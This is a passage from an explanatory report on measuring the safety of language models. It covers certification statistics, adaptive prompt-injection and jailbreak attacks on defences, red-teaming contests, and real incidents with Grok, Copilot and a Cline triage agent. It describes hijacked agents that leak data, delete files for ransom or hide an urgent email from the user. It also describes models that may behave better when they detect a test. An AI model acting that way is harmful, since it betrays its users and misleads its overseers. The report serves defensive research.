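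Suppose one in ten million ordinary prompts makes an email assistant leak a document. A test of three million randomly chosen prompts has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and the developer would then correctly conclude that fewer than one in a million ordinary prompts cause a leak. But if an attacker finds one of the failing prompts and the model responds to it the same way each time, the attack succeeds every time. More random tests could lower the developer's upper estimate of the failure rate for ordinary prompts, but they wouldn't change the attacker's success rate.

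Testers can draw prompts from a collection of attacks instead. In *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, the user specifies the distribution of prompts, such as one designed to elicit harmful responses. The system draws prompts independently from it and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of safe responses. A tester needs 299 prompts without a failure to certify with 95% confidence that at least 99% of responses are safe.

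This certificate is more relevant to security than one based on ordinary traffic, but it still covers only prompts drawn from the specified distribution. It allows up to 1% of the responses to be unsafe, and an attacker who can work out which prompts produce them can send only those prompts. An attacker can also write a prompt that the distribution would never produce.

### Limits for a single prompt

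Testers can also avoid guessing which prompts people will send by certifying one prompt at a time. The only uncertainty then comes from the model's random choice of tokens, which the tester can sample exactly as the service does. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) apply the Clopper–Pearson method to repeated responses to a prompt. This puts an upper limit on the total probability of all forbidden responses, whereas a test with greedy decoding examines only one response.

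The tests used up to 1,024 responses per question. If none of 1,024 responses is a failure, the failure rate for that prompt is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A graded measure, such as the share of a secret that a response reveals, needs a different formula, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of responses and α is the permitted chance of error. With 1,024 responses and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. This formula gives the developer a limit for every degree of leakage at once, but when no leak appears, the limit is about 13 times looser than the 0.3% limit for a pass/fail measure.

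One experiment used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the training had worked, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. Scholten and colleagues also tested three small models on 100 harmful requests and found that greedy decoding consistently underestimated how often they gave harmful answers. They note that their limits apply only to the prompts tested, so a limit for one wording may not hold for another.

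*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also studies one prompt at a time, but looks for a lower limit on the probability of harm. Sampling is a poor way to find one when failures are rare, because a test with no failures gives a lower limit of zero. In one example, a prompt produced no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

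Their method treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The model provides the probability of each branch, so the probability of any opening is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a judge considers an opening harmful, the method counts everything that follows it as harmful too. Suppose a search finds two separate harmful openings, with probabilities of one in ten million and three in ten million. The total probability of harm is then at least four in ten million, whatever the rest of the tree contains. On average, it would take about 2.5 million sampled responses to get one of these openings.

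To find such openings quickly, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless responses, then steer the search towards the harmful ones. If the steering works badly, the search finds less, but the limit remains valid because it uses the original model's probabilities. Unlike a confidence limit, it cannot be wrong through bad luck in sampling, although it depends on the judge. The limit can prove only that a prompt is dangerous, not that it is safe.

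### Randomised smoothing

A certificate can cover inputs that an attacker chooses if it limits how far the attacker may change them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed such a certificate for programs that classify images. Attackers can often make these programs mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing builds a more stable classifier from an existing one:

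1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with a spread of σ.
2. Have the original classifier label every copy. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower limit, p, on the probability that a noisy copy receives this label.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

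No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 levels of brightness.

The proof compares the clouds of noisy images around the original and the attacker's version. The clouds have the same shape and overlap heavily if the attacker's change is small, so a label that covers 99% of one must cover much of the other. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most from the change while still matching the measured p. The boundary between its two labels is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. The radius is the distance at which even this classifier's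 top label falls to 50%.

The attacker can choose any change within the radius, including one that nobody has thought of. The defender draws the noise at random, and the attacker cannot control it. The 99.9% confidence level allows for an unlucky sample when the defender estimates p, and it does not depend on how the attacker chooses the change.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly without an attack, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At a radius of 3, the best classifier reached 12%. Certifying each image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, up to 0.007% of all possible noisy copies could receive a different one, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This limits the certified radius to just below 4σ.

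### From pixels to prompts

Text has no equally natural measure of a small change. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker also doesn't need to hide the change from other people, because they usually don't see the prompt.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to defend against attacks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters often reduced the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked.

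The certificate assumes that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The probability that a random change to the prompt alters at least k characters of the suffix can then be calculated by counting, and another standard formula gives the result of the vote. But this is an assumption about how the language model behaves, and the proof for images needed no such assumption. If an attacker finds a suffix that still works after k or more of its characters have changed, the certificate does not apply.

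Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the assumption rarely holds. On two models with 7 billion parameters, attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a suffix with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. In their example, a company wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts an ε of 5%. They get a k of 6 from a curve fitted to attacks on Llama 2, and recommend ten copies of each prompt. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 random changes, their formula implies that ten copies would stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

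That figure is too optimistic if some suffixes withstand changes better than others. The formula needs the ε for a particular suffix, but the fitted curve gives an average over many. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives any change and the rest always fail after six changes. The average success rate is still 5%, but the vote never stops the resistant suffix, so the defence stops about 95% of attacks however many copies it uses. An attacker can look for resistant suffixes or avoid suffixes altogether. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language was harder to disrupt, and they exclude attackers who adapt to the random changes while the defence is checking a prompt. Random changes can also help an attacker, since Best-of-N jailbreaking relies on them.

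*Erase-and-check* makes no assumptions about fragility. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure checks the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each removal, until it has removed, say, 20 tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions as harmful.

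If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions the filter checks is the original prompt. A filter that recognises the original will therefore block every such attack. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the developer can estimate what share of harmful prompts it covers without running any attacks. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and a smaller model trained for the task recognised all 120 it was tested on. By the rule of three, the smaller model could still miss up to 2.5% of similar prompts.

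The guarantee requires much more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, because the procedure has to try every combination of tokens to remove. A 20-token prompt has about 60,000 versions with up to six tokens removed, and a 50-token prompt has about 18 million. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, checking took an average of 4.6 seconds per prompt for up to four scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. More checks also make the filter more likely to block a harmless prompt, although the smaller filter still passed more than 98% of harmless prompts.

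An attacker can defeat the guarantee with no extra effort by rewording a harmful request instead of adding to it. The filter may then recognise none of the shortened versions.

| Method | Inputs covered | Strength of the claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling a distribution of prompts | Prompts drawn from that distribution | 95% confidence that at least 99% of responses are safe | 299 responses without a failure |
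| Sampling one prompt | That prompt, at the same settings | 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3% | 1,024 responses without a failure |
| Searching the tree of responses | One prompt | Certain, but only a lower limit on harm | A guided search with access to the model's internal activity |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change to one image within a radius such as 0.5 | 99.9% confidence | 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per image |
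| SmoothLLM with the weaker assumption | Suffixes that succeed at most 5% of the time after six changes | At least 95% of attacks stopped, if the assumption holds | Ten responses per prompt |
| Erase-and-check | Up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt that the filter recognises | Certain, if the filter's verdicts do not vary | Up to 21 filter checks per prompt |

### Trials that count for less than they seem

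Even without an attacker, a large test may contain less information than the same number of independent trials. A tester might write 100 prompts and use a program to produce 30 versions of each. If all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials provide only 100 independent results, and the limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. In practice, results are rarely so closely correlated, so the correct limit usually lies between the two.

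Correlation also weakens claims about combined guardrails. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail too. If the same requests are difficult for both filters, the two together may miss nearly 1%.

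Updates create a different problem, because the test results describe the old model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They see no way to regain the earlier confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A developer who wanted to show a failure rate below one in a million by testing alone would need about three million new trials after every update. Repeating the old prompts is not enough if the developer used them to make the repair, since the model may have improved only on those prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* therefore bases its certificate on examples that were not used to develop the instructions.

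A good record with earlier versions provides only modest reassurance. If a developer's methods have met a reliability target in all n previous attempts, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next version still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. They consider even this optimistic, because new products are seldom as similar to old ones as the formula assumes.

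Unlike most ordinary programs, a language model may detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the trials come from a different distribution from real use, even if every prompt is a copy of a real one.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, testers no longer have reason to assume that the results apply to real use, even though suspicion does not prove that the model changes its behaviour. If a model shows no suspicion in only 120 of 3,000 clean trials, a cautious tester could calculate the limit from those 120 alone, which gives 2.5%. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without revealing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening. This may make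 hidden suspicion harder to detect.

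## Tests with attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks usually consists of prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers often design defences using the same prompts, so a good score may only mean that the defence stops attacks they already knew about. An attacker will try something else if those attacks fail.

An adaptive test gives the attacker details of the defence, the result of each attempt, and a budget large enough for hundreds of attempts or many hours of work. The attacker works on each scenario until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883, security engineers have assumed that attackers know the design of a system.

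### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

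The automated attacks all worked in a loop, proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the best candidates to write new ones. In one version, a language model wrote eight variations at a time and another model scored them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. In another, the researchers showed the attacking model the part of each paper that explains how the defence works, then trained the model on its own results. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

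The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads material containing injected instructions. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how much ordinary work the agent could still do.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
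|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence. A developer who relied on that attack could not have told the best defence from the worst, or noticed that the undefended model was vulnerable in three-quarters of the scenarios. PIGuard protected Gemini better than the other defences did, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed nearly in half, so some of that protection may have come from blocking more content of every kind.

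The remaining defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since only the outside material could have prompted them. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% with the full details. Keeping those details secret therefore helped a little, but most of the attacks worked without them.

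Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how hard it was, though their results give some indication. Successful searches typically needed between 13 and 46 queries against Gemini, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. The search had some help that a real attacker might lack, such as the confidence score of the filter it was trying to evade. The researchers left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because the attacks are guaranteed to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios.

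### New attacks and repeated attempts

The rise from 0% to 75% for undefended GPT-5 Mini has two possible causes. The adaptive attacker wrote better attacks, and it had up to 800 queries per scenario, while the fixed attack was a single template. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the two effects separately in an evaluation published in January 2025.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI's red team (people who attack a system to test it) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on a random selection of tasks in a simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest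 new one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments that the team had not used to develop them, so an attacker may not need to know the target's exact setting.

To measure the effect of repetition, CAISI took five malicious goals and tried each attack 25 times. Repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so some attacks must have been far less likely to work than others. In these tests, writing a better attack helped more than repeating one, though the two experiments used different goals and started from different success rates.

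The average of 57% also combined goals that differed greatly in severity. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to copy a user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. It was easy to get the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. For this reason, CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately.

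### Public competitions

People can still find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared it with their automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

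*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger contest, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents powered by 22 models to break their rules, for prizes totalling $171,800. The 44 scenarios included leaking another patient's medical records and buying a gun for a 14-year-old. Automated judges assessed the attacks, and government experts in the UK and US settled appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, and direct requests succeeded in 5.7%.

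Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and tested them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure was close to 100% for most models. More capable models were not consistently more resistant.

Gray Swan, the company that hosted this contest, ran another in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It had 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. Attackers had to cause the harmful action and also hide their success from the user. In one scenario, they had to get an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages, so that the user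 would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the contest ended.

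According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. Someone who breaks the strongest model may therefore be able to attack several others with no further effort.

### What a contest cannot measure

The success rate in a contest depends heavily on which attempts the organisers count. Participants in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted.

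The measured success rate also depends on who attacks which system. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter protected it. It is more likely that different people attempted the two challenges, or that they spent more effort on one of them, than that the filter made the model so much easier to attack. Dziemian and colleagues similarly found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results.

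Prizes and rules affect which attacks people look for. Nasr and colleagues gave $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, but a thief would care more about going unnoticed. Gray Swan's late-2025 contest rewarded concealment, but each attack had only one turn to work, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. Its results may not apply to an attacker who can adjust to the agent's replies, or to a model that reasons before it acts.

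Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This is reasonable in terms of information, but the results don't bound what a criminal group or an intelligence agency could do, which may have more skill, time and money than the participants had. Someone with an attack worth more than the prize also has a reason not to enter. However, contestants don't risk arrest or a banned account, and they get much more feedback than most real attackers.

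Organisers have started to close some of these gaps. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest to attack agents in the form customers use, with their surrounding software in place.

### How far models had improved by late 2026

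Developers publish safety results in reports called system cards. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared recent reports and found that Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with the number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

The next table gives Anthropic's figures as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in *Prompt Injection Robustness* (a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview), and on the website Superalign. The Gray Swan benchmark came out of the contest of March and April 2025.

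| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | Near zero in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding with a restricted set of tools | 0% | 0% in 200 |

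Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the late-2025 contest, at 0.5% per attempt. That figure is an average over everything participants tried, including the efforts of beginners. An attacker who started with strong, proven attacks from the benchmark and had 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

On the same benchmark, single attacks succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 but only 0.1% against Mythos Preview, a large improvement. The rate for the older Opus 4.5 was 4.7%, lower than for Opus 4.6, but this may reflect a change in the scenarios or settings, so figures from different system cards should be compared with some caution.

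Progress on this benchmark did not carry over evenly to other tasks. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark but scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. A month later, it reported that, among its safety tests for agents, Claude Opus 5 had improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and web browsing.

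A low success rate can still matter if the attacker keeps trying. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If nearly all the successes came from a few weak scenarios, the attacker would fail in most of the others.

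OpenAI has made similar progress with an automated attacker. Because its latest models had saturated the common tests, it trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Direct attacks caused one-sixth as many failures in GPT-5.6 Sol as in GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, according to The Hacker News (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks by GPT-Red, but 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the corresponding rates were 0.01% and 2.87%, based on scores in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). If the tests were the same, the failure rate fell by four-fifths for direct attacks but only by about a quarter for hidden ones.

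Training against an attacker that keeps adapting is better than training on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training of this kind produced meaningful resistance, and only to the types of attack it included. The 0.05% figure is therefore hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test, and a different attacker might do better.

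Google's models appear to have improved too, although the evidence is thinner. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, now says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks based on ones seen in practice. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result also suggests that a model can resist the attacks in every older benchmark and still fail on a new one.

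Jailbreak resistance has improved as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This score counts only the model's own refusals, not the effect of the separate classifiers OpenAI adds. The score may also depend on how long each attack lasts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

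### Measuring resistance in hours

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in the institute's early tests, even basic attacks, repeated five times, produced harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases on four models.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. According to the UK government's summary, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for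 dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

The gains are concentrated where developers have invested most. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for the whole model would not show this thirtyfold difference. The talk attributes the improvement to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models.

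Measuring the hours attackers take to find a jailbreak has some advantages over measuring their success rate. An attacker only has to find a universal jailbreak once, so the share of earlier attempts that failed matters little. The time taken is also easier to compare with an attacker's resources, and it can keep rising after the success rate has become too low to measure accurately.

The time one team takes to break a safeguard once gives only a very rough estimate of the average time. If breaks occur at random at a constant average rate and a team finds one after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from under two hours to over 200. The result also depends on the team's skill and experience, since people who have broken one version of a safeguard will probably break the next more quickly.

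New tools can also suddenly make the figure out of date. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that once took hours of expert work to break may take much less once a program can search for jailbreaks, even though the safeguard has not changed.

Measuring how long safeguards last also requires an agreed definition of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The safeguards therefore failed very quickly under the hacker's definition but had not failed under Anthropic's.

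The hours attackers need to break a safeguard are the better measure when the safeguard is meant to prevent a few catastrophic uses, because one general method is enough to defeat it. For an agent that reads thousands of messages, the attack success rate after different numbers of attempts is more useful, since an attacker can easily make many attempts. Either figure is of little use unless the tester also reports how skilled the attackers were, what they knew and how many of them failed.

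### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Many security measures work by making attacks take more effort or money than they are worth, so a defence may be useful even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they think help against unsophisticated attacks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports some supporting evidence from a ten-day contest in September 2025. About 98% of the 217 active participants completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Some of the others may have lost interest or run out of time, but the layers evidently slowed many people down.

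Raising the cost of an attack helps more if the attacker has to pay it again for each victim. Suppose an expert who charges £100 an hour needs seven hours to find a working attack on an email assistant. An attacker who spends that £700 to steal £50 from one person loses money, but if the same message works on 10,000 people, the cost is 7p each. A published jailbreak costs the next user almost nothing. Developers can keep the cost high only if they find and block working attacks before the attackers recover what they spent.

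For this reason, the severity of the harm matters as much as how hard the attack is to carry out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. He was commenting on an experiment in which all 6,000 attempts failed. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of what attackers would send, the rule of three would only put the success rate below 0.05%, which allows up to 50 successes in 100,000 messages.

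## Incidents in use and the estimation of real risk

A company can't turn an attack success rate into an expected loss without knowing how many attacks it will face and how much damage a successful one will do. Records of real incidents should supply both numbers, but the public records are too incomplete.

### A top risk with few recorded incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranking of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. Its 2026 edition, released on 4 August, again ranks prompt injection first. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

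Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, 6,639 of them were detailed enough for automated classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter. OWASP's project leaders gave the records less weight so that one unusual year could not override the vote.

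OWASP attributes the gap to what Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database. That is plausible, but OWASP could have explained a high count just as easily by saying that the risk was high. A better test would compare organisations that use similar agents but spend different amounts on defending them. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended organisations should have many more incidents.

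The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes the records as real-world security incidents, but vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A single attack can also fit several categories. If a hidden instruction makes an agent leak a file, the case could count as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or excessive agency, which is OWASP's term for giving a model more power than it needs. Most importantly, nobody knows how many agents were in use, how much untrusted material they read or how many attacks they faced, so the number of incidents cannot be converted into a rate.

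### Two demonstrations

In August 2026 Adversa AI, a company that sells security software for agents, showed that xAI's chatbot Grok could leak a user's data. The user needed only to ask Grok to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that Grok sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all prompts from that conversation, without warning the user or asking for confirmation. The instructions on the page were encrypted, so filters that only read text could not recognise them.

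Adversa carried out the attack itself on the live service and describes no victims. It told xAI about the flaw on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not reply to further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 11 weeks after the first report. Adversa does not say how many attempts failed, so the demonstration proves that the leak was possible but not that the attack works reliably.

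In the other August case, the data security company Varonis found that a single click on a link to Microsoft's own site could make Microsoft Copilot run an attacker's prompt in the victim's account. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot read an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account and sent the contents to an outside server. A related flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed even after the user changed passwords. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026.

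Varonis's findings concern Copilot Personal, and United Nations University notes that this attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. Some coverage, including SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), named the business version instead. Microsoft 365 Copilot did have a similar flaw, which Varonis disclosed in June. According to The Next Web, one click could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

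Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the August attack on real victims. But it warns that the attack sends stolen data out in a web request that looks like any other request from Copilot, and that changes to the memory create no log entry that security software would flag. If an attack leaves so few traces, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) classes the Copilot flaw as an incident because a demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". Incident counts from the monitor therefore include a flaw with no known victim.

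### Two attacks on real users

Cline, the maker of an AI programming tool, suffered an attack. In December 2025 it set up an agent to sort bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline that an attacker could use the text of a report to take over the agent and expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company did nothing about the warning until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential while replacing the exposed ones.

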